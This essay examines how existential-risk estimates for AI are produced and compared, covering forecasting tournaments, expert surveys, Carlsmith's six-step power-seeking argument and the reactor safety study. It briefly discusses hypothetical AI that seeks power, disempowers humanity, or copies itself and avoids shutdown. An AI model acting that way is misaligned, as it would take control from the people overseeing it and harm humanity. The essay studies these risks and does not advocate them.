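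In all of these cases, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did. This made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology, which may partly explain why the two groups' overall scores were nearly identical. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual forecasters couldn't beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that predicts the current trend will continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.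 There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

The Institute had hoped to learn whether better short-range forecasters are more or less worried about long-range risks. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of the various long-range risks were all close to zero.

This result can rule out a strong relationship but not a modest one. Even if all 169 participants were included, the margin of error on each correlation would be about ±0.15. A score from 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill. If half of the variation in scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear in the data as 0.2 × √0.5, or about 0.14, which is too small to distinguish from zero with that margin of error.

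A participant's score depended mostly on questions about subjects such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, which have little to do with whether AI could kill everyone. On the AI questions alone, the more worried group did better. But the four results in the table all reflect the same surprise, so they are closer to one observation than to four.

Still, the superforecasters in this tournament were not more accurate, which undermines the common argument that low estimates are more credible because superforecasters give them. The next batch of outcomes, due in 2030, will include a clearer test. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would agree by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and the experts gave 9%.

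### Newer panels

In its survey of May and June 2026, the Institute asked its standing panel, which includes superforecasters as well as AI experts, about AI-caused catastrophe in two imaginary worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is just a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for the experts:

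| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid world, the experts attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with about 30% in the slow one.

The rapid-progress figure for 2100 is slightly below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming any particular speed of progress. The difference is probably because the two studies recruited different people, rather than because four years of unexpectedly fast progress made experts less worried.

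The 2026 superforecasters gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The experts gave 62% and the public 35%. This suggests that superforecasters who give low extinction estimates may still expect AI to cause serious harm, but doubt that its accidents and attacks would ever grow large enough to end humanity.

The highest near-term estimates come from the Delphi study that Saeri and colleagues at the University of Queensland, MIT and elsewhere ran in late 2025. Over three rounds, 272 experts answered anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revised their own. They put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. For dangerous AI capabilities, they put it at 21.5%, or 12% with pragmatic countermeasures.

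By comparison, the tournament's AI experts gave only a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. The estimates differ mainly because the two studies defined catastrophe differently. The tournament required about 800 million deaths, while $100 billion in losses, less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina, was enough for the Delphi study.

The Delphi study's method probably raised the numbers further. Experts spread their probability over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and Saeri and colleagues averaged the results. An expert who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely may still put 5% on the top level to be safe, and every high answer raises a mean but not necessarily a median. Even with countermeasures, none of the 24 risks averaged below 5%.

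Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks into one probability. They didn't ask anyone for the combined probability, and the catastrophes are probably correlated. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Much of the spread depends on who answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The 1,321 who answered a question about the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of a Harvard event on AI risk asked their audience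 nearly the same question. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. The wording had changed a little and AI had advanced in the meantime, but people who attend an event on AI risk are also unlikely to be typical.

Selection probably affected the 2022 tournament too. About 42% of its experts, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that treats existential risk as a priority. One commenter on the announcement suggested that experts willing to spend months on such an odd project, when half of their colleagues gave up, must be unusually open to strange ideas. Selection can also lower the estimates. People become superforecasters by doing well on questions where the safest answer is often that little will change, so this may favour people who find drastic change hard to believe.

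Critics of the researcher survey think it is biased upwards. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how it frames the extinction question. Katja Grace, who has led the survey four times, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that misunderstandings have made people underrate its methods. She and her colleagues took steps to reduce selection bias and to measure what remained. But researchers' answers would vary widely even in a perfectly representative survey. The commentator Richard Hanania cites a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less, half gave 10% or less, and a quarter gave more than 25%. He concludes that an outsider can't just defer to the experts, because they don't agree.

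Anchoring is harder to measure. The strongest evidence is the Institute's experiment on the public, in which the median estimate for human extinction fell by a factor of 750,000 when researchers asked for odds and gave examples of unlikely events. They made both changes at once, so we can't tell which had the larger effect. A better test would also give odds for common events, such as 1 in 2 for a coin toss.

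People disagree about whether experts are as easy to sway. An employee of the Institute expected a smaller effect, since most of the experts had already thought about the question and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that even a smaller effect could be enormous. If a change of format lowered experts' answers by a factor of 10,000 instead of 750,000, a 3% estimate would still fall to about 1 in 300,000.

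Participants could also have anchored on published estimates, but that can't explain why the two groups differed. The organisers gave both groups the same list of seven earlier estimates for AI, four of which were 5%, and the superforecasters still ended up at 0.38%.

Participants' general outlook seems to explain part of the gap. Those who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, although these dangers have little in common technically. Apparently some people see the world as fragile and others see it as robust, and that view affects all their estimates.

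Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least familiar with the main ideas in AI safety were the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but it is just as possible that worried people go and learn the arguments, while others read a summary, find it unconvincing and stop. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

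Influences such as temperament and bad incentives can affect these forecasts because the evidence is thin. Astral Codex Ten points out that superforecasters and experts gave similar answers wherever there was clear past data. They broadly agreed about global warming, and the experts put the chance of a large natural pandemic at 8% and the superforecasters at 4%, both reasonable given the last few centuries. They disagreed about engineered pandemics and AI. If the main problem were temperament or bad incentives, we would expect them to disagree just as much about global warming.

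### Whether averaging helps

Since medians beat individuals on the 38 questions, it is natural to hope that they also do so for extinction. Whether they do depends on how far forecasters make the same mistakes. Suppose n forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. Compared with one forecaster, the variance of the average's error is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

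If the errors are independent, ρ is 0, and averaging 88 superforecasters reduces the variance to 1/88 of a single forecaster's. If ρ is 0.3, the variance falls only to 0.3 + 0.7/88, or about 0.31, which is about what three independent forecasters would achieve. Adding a million more people would barely help, because the 0.3 term doesn't depend on the number of forecasters.

Nobody knows how strongly forecasters' errors about AI extinction are correlated (ρ), but there are reasons to think the correlation is high. Forecasters read the same few essays and reports and know each other's published numbers. On the AI benchmarks, most of their forecasts were too low, and no method of averaging them would have corrected that.

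AI forecasters don't remove this problem. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how language models answered the question from the 2023 researcher survey, given to them word for word. Their 10% is twice the researchers' median. Even this rough agreement may not be independent confirmation, because the models learned from text that people wrote, probably including articles about that survey.

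The choice of average can matter as much as the choice of forecasters. If 55 people on a panel say 0.01% and 45 say 30%, the median is 0.01% and the mean is 13.5%. The 45 higher forecasts account for almost all of the mean, but the median would be the same however high they were. When we convert the tournament's forecasts of AI extinction to yearly risks and leave out the zeros, the mean is about nine times the median. The Institute reports medians, which sensibly protects against careless answers, but a low median doesn't mean that nearly everyone thinks the risk is small.

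Forecasting sites also have a selection problem. In summer 2022, Metaculus users put the chance of a global catastrophe this century at 30%, more than three times the superforecasters' figure. Alexander suggests this is because the site is popular with people who already worry about existential risk. By March 2026, users' mean estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, including about 3 percentage points from AI, according to an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

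### Too low or too high

The argument that forecasters underestimate the danger starts with their record of underestimating AI progress. Besides underestimating progress on the benchmarks, the tournament's superforecasters expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million. Within months, a leak suggested that GPT-4 had cost $63 million. If AI becomes powerful sooner than people expect, there is less time to make it safe.

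The 2026 panel's numbers show roughly how much this matters. Suppose, for simplicity, that the world will be either the slow one or the rapid one. A forecaster who gives the rapid world a 25% chance should put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1%, or 2%. If they had badly underestimated the speed of progress and the right figure was 75%, their estimate should rise to 4%. That would double the estimate, but even certainty about the rapid world would raise it only to 5%, so someone who arrives at 20% must also disagree with the panel about what powerful AI would do.

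Forecasters' record also gives some support to the view that they overestimate the danger. They were less accurate than a rule that predicts no change, partly because they gave too much probability to unlikely events that didn't happen. Experts also expected too much from climate technology. Extinction is an extreme case of an unlikely event, and people usually answer in whole percentages, which makes it hard to express probabilities below 1%. If the true risk is one in 100,000, rounding it up to 1% would exaggerate it a thousandfold.

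The known error about AI progress is much better documented than the suspected error about small probabilities, but it justifies raising the risk estimates only modestly, while the suspected error might justify lowering them enormously. The best evidence for the suspected error comes from members of the public, who had given extinction little thought. It shows only that their answers are unstable, since the lower answer could be the wrong one. Repeating the odds experiment with superforecasters and AI experts would show how much their estimates depend on how the question is asked, and the result would be available long before 2100.

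## Whether stating assumptions as probabilities separates strong arguments from weak ones

If rewording a question can change people's estimates of extinction risk so much, the estimates may be poor evidence of how likely extinction is. Defenders of the estimates think they are useful even if they are inaccurate, because it is harder to get away with a bad argument when you have to put a probability on each assumption.

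In a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said that people at congressional hearings and policy workshops assume the risk from AI is big enough to matter but rarely say how big they think it is. He argued that with a published set of forecasts, they could at least say whether they were more or less worried than the forecasters, and why. Hickman adds that people should record how far a given event would change their estimate.

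Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who takes a side on AI policy already relies on some estimate of the risk.
2. Stating that estimate and its assumptions as probabilities reveals conflicts and disagreements that words would hide.
3. People can find these conflicts and disagreements without waiting for a catastrophe.
4. People who find them improve their arguments.

Critical rationalists such as Masrani would reject premise 1, but most people in the debate accept it. Karger supports premise 2 with a comparison to inflation, which economists have asked professional forecasters about since the 1960s. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because economists soon learn the actual inflation rate.

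Even without an outcome, people can check whether a set of probabilities is coherent, how much the conclusion depends on each assumption, and whether someone responds to new evidence as they said they would.

### A conflict that words would hide

Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. Both would raise their estimates if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and would go up to one in a thousand. The worried person gives it an 80% chance and would go up only to 10.2%. Hickman argues that the size of each change shows how much that person expects an attack.

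But the sceptic's numbers conflict. Their overall estimate has to cover both the case where the attack happens and the case where it doesn't. The first case alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total of one in a million.

Without using numbers, the sceptic might say that AI is extremely unlikely to destroy humanity, that a huge cyberattack is also unlikely, and that an attack would make them much more worried. Nobody would object, because these words are vague enough to fit many coherent sets of probabilities. The conflict appears only when the sceptic gives the numbers.

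The sceptic could raise their overall estimate to at least one in 100,000. Or they could keep it at one in a million and either lower their estimate of the chance of an attack to 0.1% or less, or decide that an attack would raise their overall estimate to no more than one in 10,000.

The worried person's numbers are coherent. Hickman doesn't mention that they also imply an estimate of (0.10 − 0.80 × 0.102)/0.20, or 9.2%, if there is no attack. So this person has to become slightly less worried if the grid stays up, and other people can hold them to that.

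Hickman probably chose the figures only as an illustration, but the conflict still appeared in an essay defending the use of probabilities. Writing numbers down doesn't reveal such a conflict unless someone also multiplies them.

Hickman also values the record that forecasters leave as they change their minds. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, when some commentators were still writing that there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. Anyone can compare a record like this with the news and check whether it is coherent. People shouldn't be able to predict which way their own estimate will move, so someone who gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance today but expects to say 20% next year should already have a higher estimate.

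The Ukraine forecasters had news that bore directly on their question. It is much less clear how far a new AI model or a safety incident should change an estimate of extinction risk. A record of how someone's estimate has changed can show that they are paying attention to the evidence, but not that they are interpreting it correctly.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, applied this approach to the whole argument for AI risk. He divided the path to a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier steps had happened. The last column shows what the overall probability would be if the step in that row were certain and the others stayed the same.

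| Step | Carlsmith's probability | Total if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 6.4% |
| 3. AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will, but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 12.8% |
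| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

The six probabilities multiply to about 5%. Halving any of them would halve the total, but some can rise further than others. Someone who becomes certain that powerful AI is coming should raise the total only from 5% to 7.9%, while someone who becomes certain of both step 3 and step 5 should raise it to 32%. Those two steps are therefore the most important to argue about.

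In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay that builds on his model, points out that he doesn't seem to have published new probabilities for the steps. Expecting powerful AI sooner can't fully explain the increase. If step 1 were certain and his other original probabilities stayed the same, the estimate would be only 7.9%, and he had suggested adding just a point or two for scenarios that don't fit the six steps.

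The steps are even more useful for comparing people's estimates. Several researchers reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave their own probabilities for the steps. Daniel Kokotajlo's multiply to 44% and David Thorstad's to about 0.00002%, so Kokotajlo's estimate is about two million times as high.

| Step | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful AI is feasible | 77% | 75% | 1.03 |
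| 2. Strong incentives | 90% | 20% | 4.5 |
| 3. Safe AI is much harder to build | 75% | 0.1% | 750 |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 95% | 0.5% | 190 |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 98% | 98% | 1 |

The two men almost agree about when powerful AI will be feasible, and they agree completely about how bad it would be for humanity to lose power. Steps 3 and 5 account for a factor of more than 140,000 in the gap between their estimates, and the other four steps together account for a factor of only 14. Someone told only that one man thinks a catastrophe is fairly likely and the other thinks the chance is negligible could not have learned where they disagree.

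Breaking up the argument also lets critics examine one piece at a time. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, challenges mathematical results meant to show that AI systems with many different goals would all seek power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) turns Carlsmith's premises into narrower claims and looks at the evidence for them. Assigning a probability to a premise still requires arguments like these, because a figure of 0.1% for step 3 needs as much support as one of 40%.

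### How a list of steps can mislead

Carlsmith doesn't trust his total much. When he entered low and high values for every step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

A common objection is that adding steps makes any conclusion look unlikely. If someone won't give any step more than 80%, their total can't exceed about 26% with six steps or 7% with twelve. Carlsmith tested for this by merging his six steps into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The total was again about 5%. But he doubts this proves much, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

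People may also give the earlier steps too little weight when they judge the later ones. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. By step 5, the reader has to imagine a world that has deployed dangerous AI and already suffered a trillion dollars of damage. Such a world is probably bad at controlling AI, so its chance of losing control altogether may be higher than 40%. Nate Silver made a similar mistake when he gave Trump a low chance of winning the nomination.

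Some reviewers thought Carlsmith's framing made the risk look too small. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agrees that the risk is at least 5% but calls that number much too low. Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, would rather ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Reaching that state could also take many steps. If it requires five things to go right and each has an 80% chance, humanity has only a 33% chance of getting there.

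*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* criticizes the opposite trick of listing many separate ways for a disaster to happen. Ten independent routes to catastrophe with a 5% chance each give a total of 40%, even though each sounds unlikely.

One remedy is to break up the question in more than one way and compare the results. Someone who accepted both Carlsmith's 5% chance of catastrophe and the 33% chance of safety would have to work out which list was misleading, because the two should add up to roughly 100% but add up to only 38%. A single overall estimate wouldn't avoid the problem, since, as Carlsmith says, some things really do require many conditions, and a single number only hides them.

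His total also leaves out some dangers. He calls it a lower bound even for the risk from power-seeking AI, since a catastrophe could happen without all six steps. It also doesn't cover people who use obedient AI to do terrible things. Readers can't learn how much risk lies outside the six steps by checking the six probabilities.

### When the choice of average decides the answer

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* shows how much can depend on a statistical choice that few readers would notice. It reports a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, who gave probabilities for a version of Carlsmith's steps, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence. The essay's headline figure for the chance of catastrophe from an AI that humans can't control is 1.6%, but the average answers multiply to 18.7%, and respondents gave an average of 23.2% when asked for that probability directly.

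To get this figure, a computer picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers together. It repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, while about 5% were at least 50%. Low answers have a large effect because multiplying by another probability can't raise the total. If four steps have a 60% chance each and the fifth has a 10% chance, the total is at most about 1.3%, even if the sixth step is certain.

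This is a good reason to look at the whole range of results and find out whether we are in a low-risk or a high-risk world, but it doesn't mean the overall chance of catastrophe is 1.6%. When a computer picks the answers independently, the ordinary average of the results should be close to the original 18.7%. The essay gets 1.6% by using a geometric mean, which multiplies the values together and takes a root, giving small values much more influence.

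Suppose we are equally likely to live in a world with a 1% risk of catastrophe or one with a 50% risk. Out of 200 such worlds, 100 of each kind, we should expect 1 + 50 = 51 catastrophes, so the overall risk is 25.5%. The geometric mean of the odds would give 9%, and an insurer who set premiums on that basis would lose money. A geometric mean may be sensible for combining the opinions of people who disagree, but it doesn't give the probability of an event when the risk itself could be high or low. The essay acknowledges that people could dispute whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds.

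Picking each step's probability from a different person also hides the fact that people worried about one step tend to be worried about others. Suppose one person gives 90% for each of two steps and another gives 10% for each. Their totals are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Mixing their answers adds two totals of 9%, and the average falls to 25%. The essay itself calls its method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

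We can identify these problems only because the essay published its survey averages and method, which defenders of explicit numbers could cite in their favor. But a reader who saw only the headline would have got an estimate less than a tenth of what the same people gave when asked directly.

### Searching for questions that would change minds

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a study in which the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI. It ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and the other eleven were experts who worried about AI. For eight weeks they read, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. They were looking for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk, and they wanted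 ones that would have an answer by 2030.

During the study, the sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their estimates didn't give the study's arguments as the reason.

The researchers considered four explanations for the disagreement:

| Possible explanation | Finding |
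|---|---|
| The groups didn't engage with or understand each other's arguments | Probably not, since participants spent 25 to 100 hours each and could summarise the other side well |
| They expected different things by 2030 | Mostly not, since one of the best cruxes would close only about 1 point of a gap of roughly 20 |
| They expected different things in the longer run | Yes, especially about how soon AI would far surpass humans and how well society would respond |
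| They saw the world differently in general | Apparently, since sceptics assumed that the world changes slowly, while the worried group thought of animals wiped out by more intelligent species |

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance. It would raise the sceptics' estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

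These numbers are coherent, unlike those in Hickman's example. The case where METR finds such abilities contributes 0.01 × 1%, or 0.01%, which is a tenth of the sceptics' 0.1% total. If METR doesn't find them, the estimate should fall to about 0.09%. So the sceptics could honestly say that this evidence would make them ten times as worried, while expecting their estimate to barely change.

The study did locate much of the disagreement. The two groups gave similar chances, 90% and 88%, that AI would surpass humans at more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, such as a huge fall in population or very low wellbeing, the sceptics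 put the chance at 30% and the worried group at 40%. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, took this to mean that the sceptics weren't confident things would go well, but expected them to take longer to go badly.

That may be right, but the two questions differed in outcome as well as deadline. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, which is about 19 times their 0.12% for existential catastrophe by then. Timing and the milder outcomes must each account for some of the difference, but we can't tell how much.

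The study did not resolve the disagreement, even though the participants understood each other. This is evidence against premise 4, that people improve their arguments once they know where they disagree. Karger saw no sign that 1,000 hours of discussion would have worked better. Another highly informative crux for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. Following well-informed peers can be sensible, but if everyone does it, a whole group can keep its view because each member is waiting for the others to change theirs.

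The worried group failed to persuade the sceptics, who were skilled forecasters, but the sceptics also failed to persuade a group of experts, so these failures can't show which side was right. A reader who commented on the study's announcement thought the worried group's failure showed that their arguments were weak. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that we shouldn't expect one question to settle such a large dispute, because if it could, people would probably disagree less already.

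The Institute also tried to find better questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimate of human extinction from AI by 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimate.

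Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting sites. On the researchers' scale, a question that scores 100% is as informative as being told whether the extinction will happen. The best question from the interviews, about AI causing large-scale deaths and society failing to respond well, scored 6.3%, while the best popular question scored 0.28%.

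Choosing the right questions matters a lot, but even the best question would leave most of the uncertainty unresolved. The result also depends on only eight people's predictions of how they would react, and it is easy to say that evidence would change your mind. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as answers arrive from 2030 onward, whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would. The experts put more weight on whether researchers could make AI safe, while the superforecasters put more on actual harm, so evidence that persuades one group may not persuade the other.

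Researchers can also locate disagreements without asking anyone for a probability. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning in interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk mostly disagreed about what would happen and what would cause it, and rarely about current facts. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, differed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

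This weakens premise 2, because careful attention to words revealed much of what eight weeks of forecasting had. But it took numbers to show how large each disagreement was. For example, a leading crux closes only about a twentieth of the gap, and two steps explain nearly all the difference between Kokotajlo and Thorstad.

### A risk estimate from 1975

Engineers faced a similar problem in the early 1970s, when American officials wanted to know how likely a nuclear reactor was to melt down. No commercial reactor of the kind in use had melted down. A team led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT spent three years estimating the probability with fault trees, diagrams of the equipment failures that could combine to cause an accident. The team estimated how likely each failure was and calculated the probability of each combination.

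The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put a person's chance of dying in a reactor accident, with 100 plants running, at one in 5 billion per year, compared with one in 2 million for lightning. According to its summary, the reactor accident probabilities could be wrong by about a factor of five in either direction.

Nobody could check these totals, because American reactors of this kind had run for only 200 years combined, without a meltdown. That record is strong evidence only against meltdown rates above about 3/200, or 1.5% per reactor per year, which would mean more than one meltdown a year among 100 plants. It was too short to distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million.

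In 1977 the commission asked a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study, and the committee reported its findings in Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues' *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Thomas Wellock, the commission's historian, writes in his short history *The Reactor Safety Study* that the committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". It also complained that the summary's soothing tone hid the uncertainty. The commission accepted the findings and disavowed the summary, and in January 1979 its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress the commission's new policy on the study.

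Reviewers disagreed about whether the study had made reactors look too safe. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the average estimate of the risk was probably 12 times too high. It agreed with Lewis that the study had been overconfident, however, because it found the stated range of error 13 times too narrow. *WASH-1400* (1981) cites the Electric Power Research Institute's view that the study might have understated its uncertainty, but not necessarily by much.

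Two months after the commission distanced itself from the study, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as important causes of meltdowns, and both contributed to the accident. Lewis had already said in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television interview, that his committee wanted regulators to use the study's method to find weak points and direct their work there. By 1982 the commission's chairman considered such assessments important for licensing, reactor design and research priorities.

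The accident didn't show that the totals were right, since a single meltdown is little evidence about a rate. But a ranking can be useful even if the totals are wrong. If every failure is ten times as likely as the engineers thought, all paths that require two failures are 100 times as likely, and their order stays the same. The ranking may not hold when paths require different numbers of failures. Suppose one path requires a single failure with an estimated probability of one in 10,000, and another requires two failures with an estimated probability of one in 1,000 each. The first looks 100 times as likely as the second. But if every failure is actually 100 times as likely as estimated, the two paths are equally likely.

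Estimates of AI risk might help in the same way. Carlsmith's steps suggest that the most valuable research would be on how hard it is to make AI safe and whether people could recover after a serious failure. But the reactor engineers had some data on how often equipment failed, while most of Carlsmith's probabilities are judgements.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also break AI disasters into stages, such as the first failure, its spread, failed attempts to stop it and failed attempts to recover. They decline to give a numerical probability of extinction and warn that evidence for one stage doesn't support the whole path. This avoids the false precision that discredited the reactor study's summary. But without even rough probabilities, it is hard to tell which stage deserves the most attention.

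### How a coherent argument can still be bad

The reactor study's total could have been badly wrong even if its arithmetic was perfect, because the study could have left out an important path or used poor data. AI estimates can be wrong in the same way. Kokotajlo's six probabilities are coherent, and so are Thorstad's, but at least one set must be very far from what the evidence supports.

It is also easier to be coherent if you say less. Someone who gives only a p(doom) can't contradict themselves, because they have given no other number that could conflict with it. Carlsmith and Hickman published several connected numbers, which gave critics more to examine. Asking people for the probabilities behind their p(doom) is therefore a better test than asking only for the p(doom).

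When estimates conflict, coherence doesn't determine which one to change. The sceptic in Hickman's example could remove the conflict by raising their estimate of extinction to one in 100,000, or by cutting the chance of a grid-stopping cyberattack from 1% to 0.1%. If 1% was the better estimate, the second choice would make their views coherent but less accurate. Someone determined to keep a conclusion can usually find numbers that allow it, and a longer argument gives them more numbers to adjust.

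But to defend a claim about extinction that nobody can check, the sceptic now has to defend an unusually low estimate for a cyberattack. Other forecasters can question that estimate, and it would look very bad if an attack happened.

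## What numbers tell the public and policymakers that words do not

Most people first hear an existential risk estimate in a headline or a speech, so they can't ask for the numbers behind it as forecasters can when they argue about one. Defenders of these estimates think "10%" still tells the public more than "a serious risk" does, while critics think it mostly makes a guess look like a measurement.

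### How people read "unlikely"

People accept it when experts say that humans are unlikely to reach Mars by 2050. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Alexander argues that a percentage is the same kind of statement, but more precise. Reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050 is "very unlikely", but Pluto is much easier to reach. A speaker with four phrases has only four options, compared with about a hundred when using whole percentages. Experts could invent more phrases, but they would have to make sure that everyone knew what each one meant. A space agency might plan differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance, though both are "unlikely".

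In 1951, an official American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior State Department official asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65%, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. They had approved the same sentence while disagreeing about whether an attack was likely.

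Later surveys found the same problem. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports general agreement about what "probable" means but much disagreement about most other expressions. The CIA veteran Richards Heuer reported that 23 NATO officers also gave widely varying percentages for such phrases.

Kent proposed giving each phrase a fixed range:

| Phrase | Chance that it happens |
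|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% |
| Probable | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% |

This scale suits questions about wars and airfields, but it works badly for extinction. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of killing everyone would have to say AI will "almost certainly not" do so. The same phrase covers the 3% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is too low for the table. For risks that small, a speaker needs a number such as "1 in 1,000".

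Word scales can be improved by basing them on evidence of what people take the words to mean. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) did this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, and readers understood their scales better than those used by the UN's climate panel and by American and British intelligence. But people reading a news story don't usually have the definitions in front of them.

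Numbers can also be more precise than the evidence justifies. Kent first tried eleven levels of probability but gave up because his analysts' information didn't support such fine distinctions. Alexander replies that skilled forecasters can make fine distinctions, and that events to which superforecasters give a 23% chance happen closer to 23% of the time than 20%. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) examined 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that rounding them to a few verbal categories made them less accurate. This is good evidence for using numbers on geopolitical questions like these, but it gives us no reason to think that the difference between a 10% and a 12% chance of extinction is meaningful.

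### Fears turned into numbers and back

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that policymakers benefit from the extra detail. In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, they argue that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, and policymakers then turn the numbers back into vague fears. Their example is Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission bewildered experts by calling her views techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call a number optimistic only if it were about a thousand times lower, or roughly 1 in 7,000.

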